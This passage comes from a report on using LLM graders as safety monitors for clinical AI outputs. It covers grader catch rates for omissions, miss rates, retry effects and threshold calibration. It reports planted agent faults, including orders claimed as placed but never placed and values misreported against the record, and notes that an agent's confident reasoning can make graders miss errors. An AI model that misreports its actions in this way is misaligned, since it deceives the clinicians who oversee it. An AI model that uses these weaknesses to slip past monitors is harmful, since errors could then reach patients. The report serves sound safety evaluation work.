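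This weakness matters because omissions are common and often serious. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) tested AI systems on real requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. The worst system gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Across systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or treatment.

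The Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Clinicians and five LLM graders used eleven criteria to score answers to community health workers' questions. Four of the five LLM graders were too lenient about irrelevant content but not about omitted information.

But the two studies measured different things. Williams and colleagues compared average scores, and counted a grader as equivalent to clinicians if its expected score on a criterion was within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. A grader could meet that standard for omissions while marking down complete answers and missing the omissions in others. The Rwandan result shows that graders can be about as severe on omissions as clinicians are on average, but not that they can tell which answers have omissions.

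Even by this standard, the graders did poorly overall. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the clinicians on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

### Giving the grader a list of facts

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones. Their pipeline works in four steps:

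1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The grader checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

An alternative to the pipeline is a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them, with a generous allowance for reasoning. It costs about a tenth as much per note.

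| Grader | Notes with a missing fact that it flags | Complete notes that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Best scoring version, open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no version, open question | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Production grader, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Fact-list pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. In one comparison, an ordinary grader correctly ranked 57% of the pairs with a missing fact. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 63%, and a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 79%. How the pipeline combines the verdicts also affects how many incomplete notes it catches. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and incomplete notes 92.9%, so a percentage score barely separates them. With the same verdicts and a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold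 on that percentage caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

The single prompt still missed 63% of the incomplete notes, and 41% of those that lacked a critical fact. Both methods did worst when the removed fact was still stated in another part of the note. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the pipeline's rule caught none. These misses are probably less dangerous, because a clinician who read the whole note would still come across the fact.

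The pipeline also resembles the process Fox and colleagues used to build their test, which could inflate its results. They answer that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts, ranked the pairs about as well. But they wrote that method too, so a test by another group would be more convincing. The thresholds also don't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, but only 56% of the commercial notes in which reviewers found no error scored 10.

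Closed questions help explain why some other studies report much better agreement. Williams and colleagues cite HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they examined. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, for example that the answer must name a drug and its dose, and the grader marks each one as met or unmet rather than judging whether the answer is complete.

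The NOHARM benchmark uses a similar design. Specialists rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across 100 cases, so a grader can find missing recommendations by checking an output against the list. The specialists' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. This agreement supports the list but doesn't show how accurately software applies it. Both benchmarks suit testing before release, but a live message has no such list unless software first derives one from the record or the transcript.

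A grader can also match human agreement more easily where people disagree with each other. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two human reviewers and an LLM grader rated 100 answers to public health questions. The grader's kappa with one of the reviewers was about 0.55, and the reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.56. By that measure the grader did about as well as a second reviewer, but factual consistency, which matters most for safety, was the hardest criterion for both the reviewers and the grader.

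### What the grader can see

An AI agent in a health record looks up results and proposes orders, so much of what it does never appears in its final message. Ghafouri had six open models grade 416 runs by such agents, each with one planted error, and separately grade the correct originals. The graders saw varying amounts of evidence. The gap in the table below is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of matching correct runs flagged, in percentage points. A grader that flags at random has a gap of zero.

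| What the graders saw | Gap, final answer unchanged by the error | Gap, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| Also the agent's searches and orders | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| Also the record's replies | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

Seeing the record's replies helped graders a lot with both kinds of error. It also reduced false alarms from 39% to 7%, probably because a grader who can see the laboratory result doesn't have to guess whether an order was justified. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made graders worse at spotting values the agent had misreported, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong number look deliberate.

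The wording of the grader's prompt mattered less than the evidence it was given. Ghafouri tested a general instruction, a step-by-step instruction and a clinical safety checklist, and with the same evidence the gap changed by at most 10 points. The record's replies added 39 points. Prompts had larger effects in the Essen study, but the direction of those effects varied between models. Providing more evidence is the safer choice, because a grader can't check a potassium level that isn't in its input, whatever the prompt.

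Even with all the evidence, the graders caught some types of fault far more often than others. The next table shows the share of faulty runs caught by the graders and by fixed rules applied to the full record.

| Planted fault | Faulty runs | Average single grader | Majority of six graders | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
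| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order never placed but reported as done | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The graders caught 95% of skipped laboratory checks, even though these are omissions. They probably knew what to look for because an order for potassium suggests which result the agent should have looked up. But the 95% overstates how well they distinguished faulty runs from correct ones. It was at most 74 points higher than the rate at which they flagged the matching correct runs, so they flagged at least a fifth of those too.

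Misreported values were the hardest fault for graders to catch, even though the grader had both the reported number and the true one. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations graders gave for calling a run safe. In nine, the grader mentioned the contradiction but didn't think it important enough to flag. The contrast between changed and missing facts is therefore clear for clinical notes but less so for agents' actions.

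MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other grader caught all nine. It had also done worst in Essen, so medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will be a good safety screen.

Graders and rules missed different faults. The graders found nearly all the wrong units and codes, most of which the rules missed, while the rules found every ignored result and every order that the agent had only claimed to place. Together, the rules and the majority of graders caught 97% of the faults. The dozen or so that both missed must all have been misreported values, because every other kind of fault was always caught by one or the other.

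The 97% is probably optimistic for live use, because several of the planted faults are what the rules check for, and natural errors won't always match a rule. Ghafouri also used the same rules to select the correct runs, so the rules could not raise false alarms on them, and how much clinician time the combination would take remains unknown. Using fixed rules alongside graders still makes sense, because the rules take few resources to run and catch some of the errors graders miss.

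### Juries and shared mistakes

Adding more LLM graders helps much less than adding rules. Ghafouri's best single grader had a gap of 81 points, and all six together had a gap of about 85. If six graders each caught 84% of the faults and their mistakes were independent, at least four of them would flag about 94% of the faults. The majority caught only 87%, because the graders tended to miss the same faults. Voting lowered the catch rate for misreported values. An average grader caught 49% of them and the majority caught 35%, because a majority vote misses any fault that only a minority of graders catch.

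Other attempts to combine several grades gave similar results. In Essen, a majority vote of three models brought no measurable gain. In Rwanda, the best jury matched clinicians on five criteria instead of four, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit those same clinicians' scores. A jury with equal weights matched them on only one criterion. Fox and colleagues asked the same grader eight times, which raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by less than four percentage points on average.

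The LLM graders in the Rwandan study also agreed more with each other than with clinicians. The average kappa was 0.53 between two LLM graders, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician. The LLM graders were all poor at detecting demographic bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that an output is safe, even when the models come from different companies.

Disagreement between graders from different companies can also be a poor guide to which answers are unsafe. Afrasyab had a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, rate 3,534 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had already rated. GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 of them as unsafe, and Sonnet alone flagged 15. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged. They were able to judge 46 of these and found all 46 acceptable. A hospital that sent every disagreement to clinicians would have had them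 review all 46 unnecessarily. Sonnet looks like the better grader on this evidence, but its catch rate is unknown because the separate sample for measuring catch rates contained only one unsafe answer that Sonnet had rated.

A second check adds more when it works differently from the first. Fox and colleagues' single prompt flagged an incomplete note from 77 of the 112 consultations in their test, and adding the fact-list pipeline raised that to 84. A hospital that can afford a second check should therefore choose rules or a list of facts before another general-purpose grader.

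### Does a grader favour its own model family?

A model might rate outputs from its own family too highly because it recognises their style or shares their misconceptions. The Rwandan study offers some support for this. The odds of a higher rating were 1.66 times as great for answers from the grader's own family when Gemini graded, and 1.23 times as great when GPT-5 did. But GPT-OSS showed no clear preference, and MedGemma rated answers from its own family lower. The clinicians showed the strongest preference, with odds 2.65 times as great for answers written by other clinicians.

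The share of faults that Ghafouri's graders caught was 10 percentage points lower in runs by agents from their own model family. The gap disappeared once Ghafouri controlled for the types of fault in those runs, so it does not appear to reflect favouritism.

The Essen study suggests that the preference extends beyond a grader's own model family. Pakull and colleagues showed their graders pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a clinician and one by Qwen3-235B, and then reversed the order. All six graders switched towards the AI-written summary more often than towards the human one. Qwen3-235B was one of the graders, but others favoured its summaries more strongly than it did. Pakull and colleagues therefore attribute most of the effect to a shared preference for the style of AI-written text. If they are right, a grader from another company would be prone to much the same bias.

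Besides sharing a style, a generator and its grader may share a gap in medical knowledge or rely on the same incomplete guidance. Comparisons of ratings don't isolate either problem. The Mayo grader caught 90% of its own base model's errors, so a grader can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the generator. It is unclear how many of its 35 misses came from that overlap, but Collaco and colleagues could test this by having a different model grade the same 1,285 exchanges.

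## How low the miss rate must be

A grader that catches 90% of errors may be good enough for one service and dangerous for another, depending on how often the generator is wrong, how many flagged errors clinicians recognise, and how many undetected errors the hospital will tolerate.

### Counting escaped errors

As before, *p* is the error prevalence and *c* the grader's catch rate. Let *h* be the share of flagged errors that the adjudicating clinician catches. Clinicians then stop a share *pch* of all outputs, and the other errors escape:

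escaped errors per output = *p* − *pch* = *p*(1 − *ch*)

In the invented blood-thinner example, 20 of 1,000 replies are wrong and the grader catches 80% of them. If the clinician recognises 90% of the flagged errors, *ch* is 72%. The other 28% of the errors, between five and six replies, reach patients.

The formula assumes that clinicians' corrections are right. It also requires a value of *h* specific to flagged errors. A hospital can't take this value from a study in which clinicians searched unsorted outputs, because the errors a grader flags may be easier or harder to recognise than the rest.

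The false alarm rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it can still affect safety. If most flags are false alarms, clinicians may start approving flagged outputs without much thought, which would lower *h*.

### The catch rate a hospital needs

Suppose clinicians catch every flagged error, so that *h* is 1. If the hospital tolerates *r* escaped errors per output, then *p*(1 − *c*) must be no more than *r*, which gives:

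*c* ≥ 1 − *r*/*p*

| Error prevalence | Catch rate needed for 1 escaped error in 100 outputs | For 1 in 1,000 | For 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 27.8% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

The last row uses the error prevalence in the Mayo Clinic study. At that prevalence, the grader could miss only one error in 2,780 if escaped errors are to stay at or below 1 in 10,000 outputs. At 2% prevalence, it could miss one in 200.

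Such catch rates are also hard to prove. The Mayo physicians found 357 incorrect answers. Even if the grader had flagged all of them, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would have been about 99%, which is too low for a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 2% prevalence.

If clinicians miss some flagged errors, the requirement becomes *c* ≥ (1 − *r*/*p*)/*h*, which can be impossible to meet. With 2% prevalence and clinicians who catch 90% of flagged errors, two errors per 1,000 outputs would escape even with a perfect grader, twenty times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The hospital would then need better review of flagged outputs or a generator that makes fewer errors. Halving the generator's errors halves the escaped errors, provided the grader and the clinicians catch the same shares as before.

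### The Mayo grader at a lower prevalence

The Mayo grader caught 90.2% of incorrect answers and wrongly flagged 5.4% of correct ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers, at the study's prevalence of incorrect answers and at a prevalence of 2%.

| Per 1,000 answers | 27.8% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 251 | 18 |
| Errors missed | 27 | 2 |
| False alarms | 39 | 53 |
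| Answers sent to clinicians | 290 | 71 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 87% | 25% |

At 2% prevalence, clinicians would read 71 answers instead of 1,000, and three-quarters of the 71 would be acceptable. Two missed errors in 1,000 answers would still be twenty times the limit of 1 in 10,000. With this catch rate, and if clinicians made no mistakes, the assistant could be wrong only about once in 1,000 answers before the pipeline exceeded that limit.

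These figures assume that the grader's rates stay the same as the assistant improves, but they may change. A developer who reduces the error rate from 28% to 2% will probably remove the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to detect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar effect on three sets of programming problems, where software that accepts or rejects AI answers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers when more capable models had written them. For software that returns a score, Iyengar traced this increase to the threshold for accepting an answer, so recalibrating the threshold may reverse some of it.

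The mix of errors may change as well. The Mayo grader flagged 294 of 324 faulty replies to questions within the assistant's remit (91%), but 28 of 33 faulty replies to questions outside it (85%). The second group is small, so the difference could be due to chance. The false alarm rate might fall, because many false alarms were complaints about vague answers, and a better assistant might give fewer vague answers. Collaco and colleagues warn that their results validate one complete set-up in one health system, not LLM judges in general.

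### Comparison with clinicians who read everything

A limit of 1 in 10,000 may be stricter than anything patients have now, since clinicians who read every output also miss errors. If they catch a share *h*₀ when they read everything, *p*(1 − *h*₀) errors escape per output. The pipeline is at least as safe only if:

*ch* ≥ *h*₀

This comparison doesn't depend on how often the generator is wrong, because error prevalence cancels out. The two invented cases below use the Mayo catch rate and 20 errors in 1,000 outputs.

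| | Hurried clinicians | Careful clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught when reading everything (*h*₀) | 60% | 85% |
| Share caught among flagged errors (*h*) | 85% | 90% |
| Share the whole pipeline catches (*ch*) | 77% | 81% |
| Errors that escape full review | 8 | 3 |
| Errors that escape the pipeline | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Is the pipeline at least as safe? | Yes | No |

The careful clinicians also do better when they read only flagged outputs, but not by enough to make up for the errors the grader misses. With a catch rate of 90.2%, *h* must be at least 11% higher than *h*₀, in relative terms, for the pipeline to catch as many errors as clinicians who read everything. If clinicians are no better at spotting errors when they read only flagged outputs, any grader that misses errors makes the process less safe.

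Because *h* can't exceed 1, the grader's catch rate must also be at least as high as *h*₀. This requirement is hard to meet for missing information. In the earlier experiment on omissions, the best single prompt flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes. A pipeline using that prompt could match full review only if clinicians who read every note noticed no more than 36.9% of such omissions. A doctor who has just seen the patient may well notice more.

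### How often clinical outputs are wrong

The largest set of sentence-by-sentence checks comes from Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops AI for clinical notes. On the CREOLA platform, 50 doctors checked 450 GPT-4 notes against the consultation transcripts. Two doctors reviewed each note for hallucinations, meaning statements the transcript didn't support, and for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

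| | Sentences checked | Errors | Error rate | Major errors | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 | 16.7% |

Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more often major. In absolute terms, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

These percentages are small because they count sentences, but a grader usually routes whole notes. The 84 major hallucinations made up 0.65% of note sentences. Because the notes averaged 29 sentences, those hallucinations could have affected up to 19% of notes, or fewer if some notes contained several. If 19% of notes were faulty, a hospital that tolerates a major hallucination in one note per 1,000 would need a grader that catches about 99.5% of faulty notes. If the hospital mistakenly used 0.65% as the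 prevalence, it would conclude that catching 85% was enough.

The average also doesn't describe any one product, because the 450 notes came from 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows. When GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts before writing, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A later version with a fixed output format and detailed style rules produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. GPT-4 is now an old model, but these results show how much a developer can lower the prevalence of major errors before using a grader.

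Newer systems still make errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. An AI model listed possible errors in the resulting 565 notes and set aside the less important ones. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third model settled disagreements. After this process, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. The scribes had no access to patient records, which may have led them to invent names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error, the share was 24.8%.

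The error count depended heavily on the standard of review. For a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same candidate errors under a lenient instruction instead of a strict one. The share of candidates it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of those notes judged to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%.

Clinicians who checked small samples upheld 32 of 33 errors that had survived the strict review. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be errors. The strict count may therefore be too low, although clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a reviewer shows them. In either case, *p*, *c* and *r* must all use the same definition of an error, so a catch rate for errors that survived a strict review can't be combined with a prevalence from a lenient one.

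### A separate limit for each level of severity

The maximum miss rate should be lower for wrong insulin doses than for misspelt names. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how common errors are by severity. In the summer of 2024, physicians at the University of California, Davis, checked 356 AI-drafted notes of their own visits and rated the potential harm of any errors from 0 to 5. In 32% of the notes, at least one error scored 1 or more. In 5.3%, an error scored 4 or 5, which meant a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such error was a wrong drug dose in the treatment plan.

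Suppose a hospital tolerates a serious error in one note in 10,000 and a milder one in one note in 20. If clinicians catch every flagged error, the required catch rates are:

| Worst error in the note | Prevalence | Tolerated rate | Required catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 or 5 | 5.3% | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Rated 1 to 3 | 26.7% | 1 in 20 | 81% |

Adding the two tolerated rates would give a single required catch rate of 84%. A grader could meet it by flagging all 95 notes with only milder errors and just two of the 19 with serious errors.

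Serious errors also occur in AI advice to clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 AI outputs linked to red alerts. The system raised these alerts when it classified a clinician's documented information as wrong or harmful. The experts rated 3.1% of the outputs somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate. Limiting missed errors from the worst group alone to 1 in 10,000 outputs would require catching 99.1% of them. The sample covers only cases that triggered an alert, so the prevalence across all the system's advice could differ.

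Some kinds of error also need their own limits. Ghafouri compared LLM graders and fixed rules with a benchmark's own grader, which checks an agent's work against reference answers. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the planted faults, more than either the rules or a majority of the LLM graders. But it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The same fault occurred in nine of the 587 unaltered runs it accepted, where the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result that justified the decision.

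Broad categories of likelihood are too imprecise for the most dangerous errors. CREOLA's risk scheme combines the harm an error could cause, up to the death of several patients, with how often it occurs. Its lowest frequency band, "very low", covers everything under 1%, so it would include both an error in one message in 150 and an error in one in 10,000. Across the 146,000 conversations in the Dartmouth data, the first rate would produce about 970 errors and the second about 15.

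### Regenerating an output until it passes

Retries weaken the screen most on questions that the generator always gets wrong. If the grader misses a share *m* of these errors, independently each time, the chance that a wrong version passes within *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

With a miss rate of 10%, the chance that a wrong answer gets past the grader is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three, 41% after five and 65% after ten. If 20 of 1,000 questions are of this kind, sending every flagged answer to a clinician leaves two wrong answers undetected, while allowing ten attempts leaves 13. The extra attempts reduce the grader's effective catch rate on those questions from 90% to 35%.

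Most questions are not so hopeless. Iyengar derives an exact formula for generators that are sometimes right. If each attempt is right with probability *q* and the grader's false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of passed outputs that are wrong is:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) + *q*(1 − *f*)]

This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts can't reduce it. The table uses the Mayo rates and assumes that attempts are independent.

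| Chance that the generator answers this question correctly | Wrong answer passes on a single attempt | Wrong answer passes if the system retries until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 48% |
| 0% | 9.8% | 100% |

Retrying does little harm if errors are random slips that could occur on any question, as in the first row. But it is dangerous if the generator gets the same questions wrong every time, for instance because its sources lack the hospital's guidance. Iyengar found this pattern in competition mathematics, where a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

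The grader's mistakes may not be independent either. In another mathematics test, about a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight LLM judges. If the grader's verdict depends only on the mistake and not on its wording, every version will get the same verdict. The chance of the error getting through in ten attempts would then be 10% rather than 65%, but the retries would achieve nothing. Real systems probably fall between independent and identical verdicts, since a new version may word the same mistake more persuasively.

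The problem was known before clinical pipelines used LLM graders in this way. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that repeated attempts can't make up for a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. In its programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten when the scoring penalized accepting a wrong answer. A hospital should measure its catch rate on the whole process, including retries, because the rate for a single verdict will be too high.

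### Limits that researchers have proposed

Numerical limits for clinical graders are rare. In their MedJUDGE framework, Li and colleagues propose limits on the combined error rate of all the LLM judges in a system. This rate should stay below 30% if errors affect only research, below 10% if a clinician verifies the result before use, and below 5% if an error could directly harm a patient.

The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where agreement between physicians had an F1 score of at most 0.73. Li and colleagues treat the remaining 0.27 as unavoidable disagreement and argue that software shouldn't add more uncertainty than that. They set the other two limits by tightening the first in proportion to risk, and describe all three as preliminary.

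These limits don't work for a safety screen, because an overall error rate has the same weakness as percent agreement. At 2% prevalence, a grader that passes everything has an error rate of only 2%, which meets the strictest limit. The Mayo grader would fail with an error rate of 5.5%, or about 55 wrong decisions per 1,000 outputs, even though 53 of them would be false alarms.

The framework's formula for judges working in sequence has a similar problem. Three judges that are each independently wrong 15% of the time have a 39% chance of making at least one mistake. But if a flag from any judge sends the output to a clinician, adding judges reduces misses and increases false alarms. A usable standard would need separate limits for misses and false alarms.

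Other work offers methods or opinions but doesn't set limits for graders. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* calculates how accurate an AI adviser must be to keep errors within a tolerated rate, given how much nurses rely on its advice. In the simulation, novice nurses on complex tasks made errors about 26% of the time when the AI was 70% accurate.

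*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports a poll of 44 Danish radiology staff, including secretaries as well as radiologists, on the acceptable error rate for reading knee X-rays. The average answer was 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans, but individual answers varied so widely that these averages hardly represent a shared standard. According to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), which introduces a Swedish survey on the same question, developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI themselves.

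A hospital could instead base its limit on the error rate of the work that AI replaces. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Errors with a high potential for harm appeared in eight of 256 records by DeepSeek, five of 256 by ChatGPT and two of 256 by physicians. To bring the AI records down to the physicians' rate, the grader and the adjudicating clinicians together would have to catch 75% of DeepSeek's high-harm errors, or 60% of ChatGPT's. Two errors are too few to set a limit, since the physicians' true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.8%. A hospital using this method would first need to review several thousand of its own clinicians' records.

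## Setting the threshold from labelled cases

A threshold that suits one model or task may not suit another, so a hospital has to set its own using outputs its clinicians have labelled. It can use the same labels to estimate how far the true error rate at that threshold could be from the rate observed in the labelled outputs.

### From labels to a threshold

The team draws a random sample of the outputs the grader will score, and clinicians label each one acceptable or wrong without seeing the grader's score. For each candidate threshold, the team counts how many outputs would pass and how many of those are wrong.

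The observed error rate is not enough, because a sample can contain few errors by luck. The team needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the count. The usual exact method, Clopper–Pearson, dates from 1934. If *m* outputs pass and *w* of them are wrong, the 95% bound is the rate at which only 5% of such samples would contain *w* errors or fewer. With no errors, the bound *R* solves (1 − *R*)^*m* = 0.05, so:

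*R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

For 300 passed outputs with no errors, *R* is 0.99%. Three errors raise it to 2.56%, although the observed rate is only 1%.

| Errors among passed outputs | 95% upper bound if 300 pass | Passed outputs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

Suppose the hospital tolerates errors in 1% of passed outputs. Its clinicians have labelled 1,000 outputs and found 20 wrong. The grader scores each output's risk of error from 0 to 100. The counts in this example are invented.

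| Threshold | Outputs that pass | Errors among them | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 20 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.60% |
| 30 | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 0.90% |
| 40 | 850 | 4 | 0.47% | 1.07% |
| 100 (everything passes) | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2.89% |

The team chooses 30, the most permissive threshold whose bound stays within the limit. Clinicians would read 300 of the 1,000 outputs, and the grader would catch 18 of the 20 errors. A threshold of 40 would halve the number of outputs they read and may well be safe, but this sample is too small to show that. If a sample twice as large had 8 errors among 1,700 passed outputs, the bound for 40 would fall to 0.85% and the team could use that threshold.

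Stricter limits need far more labels. Even if no errors turn up, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires labelling 2,995 passed outputs, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Clinicians cost $9.17 per response in the Rwandan study, and at that rate labelling 30,000 outputs would cost about $275,000.

### Testing many thresholds

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so a team that tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one is more likely to accept an unsafe threshold. With 20 unsafe thresholds and independent results, the chance that at least one looks safe could reach 64%. Real thresholds share most of their cases, so the chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

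The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowed chance of a wrong bound equally among the candidate thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound must hold with 99.75% confidence. If 300 passed outputs contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then 1.98% instead of 0.99%.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The team starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can end up with an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly approves the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Unsafe thresholds further down add no risk, because the team reaches them only if it has already made that mistake. In the example, the team would approve 10, 20 and 30, then stop when 40 fails.

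For a 1% limit, the team should start the search at a threshold that passes at least 299 outputs, and should choose that threshold without looking at the labels. If the search started at the strictest threshold and only 50 outputs passed, the bound on the error rate would be 5.8% even with no errors, and the search would end with nothing approved.

Researchers disagree about whether the fixed order assumes that an LLM judge's agreement with people rises with its confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, justify the order by observing that LLM judges tend to disagree with people more often as their confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that GPT-4's agreement with people does not always rise with its confidence, and treat this as a weakness in the guarantee. But Kotte (2026), in *When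 Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out that the fixed order is valid without that assumption. If Kotte is right, agreement that rises unevenly with confidence makes the search stop too early, which takes more of clinicians' time but does not make the chosen threshold unsafe.

### Where the score comes from

A grader's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct, though it is the easiest score to get. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models on choosing the better of two answers. It measured how often a correct verdict got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50. The probability the model assigned to its verdict, which software can read directly from some models, scored between 0.66 and 0.80.

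Both measures also tend to be too high. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by about 20 percentage points on average. They reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points by asking the model for several verdicts, each time showing it examples labelled by a different person, and averaging the results.

Repeated sampling uses the share of repeated answers that agree as its score. This was the best score on seven of the eight data sets Kotte tried, with values of 0.60 to 0.82 on those seven, but the models were answering questions and extracting data rather than grading.

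Another option is to pass outputs when two models agree. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had pairs of models sort 300 patient messages into four levels of urgency. The paired models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages, which would go to a person. When they agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time, and only about a quarter of the time when both chose "urgent clinician review". Two researchers, not clinicians, set the correct labels, but the result is still a strong reason not to pass messages on agreement alone.

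The score has to rank risky outputs above safe ones, or the threshold will send too many acceptable outputs to clinicians. It doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because the labelled cases show how often outputs with each score are wrong. It should measure the risk that the output is wrong, not the grader's confidence in its verdict. If high confidence were enough to pass, a reply graded as dangerous with 99% confidence would pass.

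### What the published guarantees cover

Several methods add a formal guarantee to this procedure. They let an LLM judge withhold its verdict when its confidence is low, and the guarantee limits the error rate among the verdicts it does give. The tests of these methods used general chat, summaries and trivia rather than clinical outputs.

| Method | Judge's task | What the method limits | How firmly |
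|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust or Escalate* | Choose the better of two texts | Share of accepted choices that differ from the human majority | With a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the labelled sets a team might draw |
| *SCOPE* | Choose the better of two texts | Share of accepted choices that differ from the human label | On average over labelled sets and future cases |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* | Mark an answer right or wrong | Share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, in either direction | With 95% probability, for thresholds fixed in advance |

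Jung and colleagues show the value of the confidence bound. They calibrated on 500 labelled pairs of summaries, aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Without the bound, GPT-4 reached the target in only 47.5% of runs. With the bound, and with two cheaper models judging the easier pairs, the system reached it in 90.8% of runs. It accepted 55.7% of the pairs, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4 without the bound.

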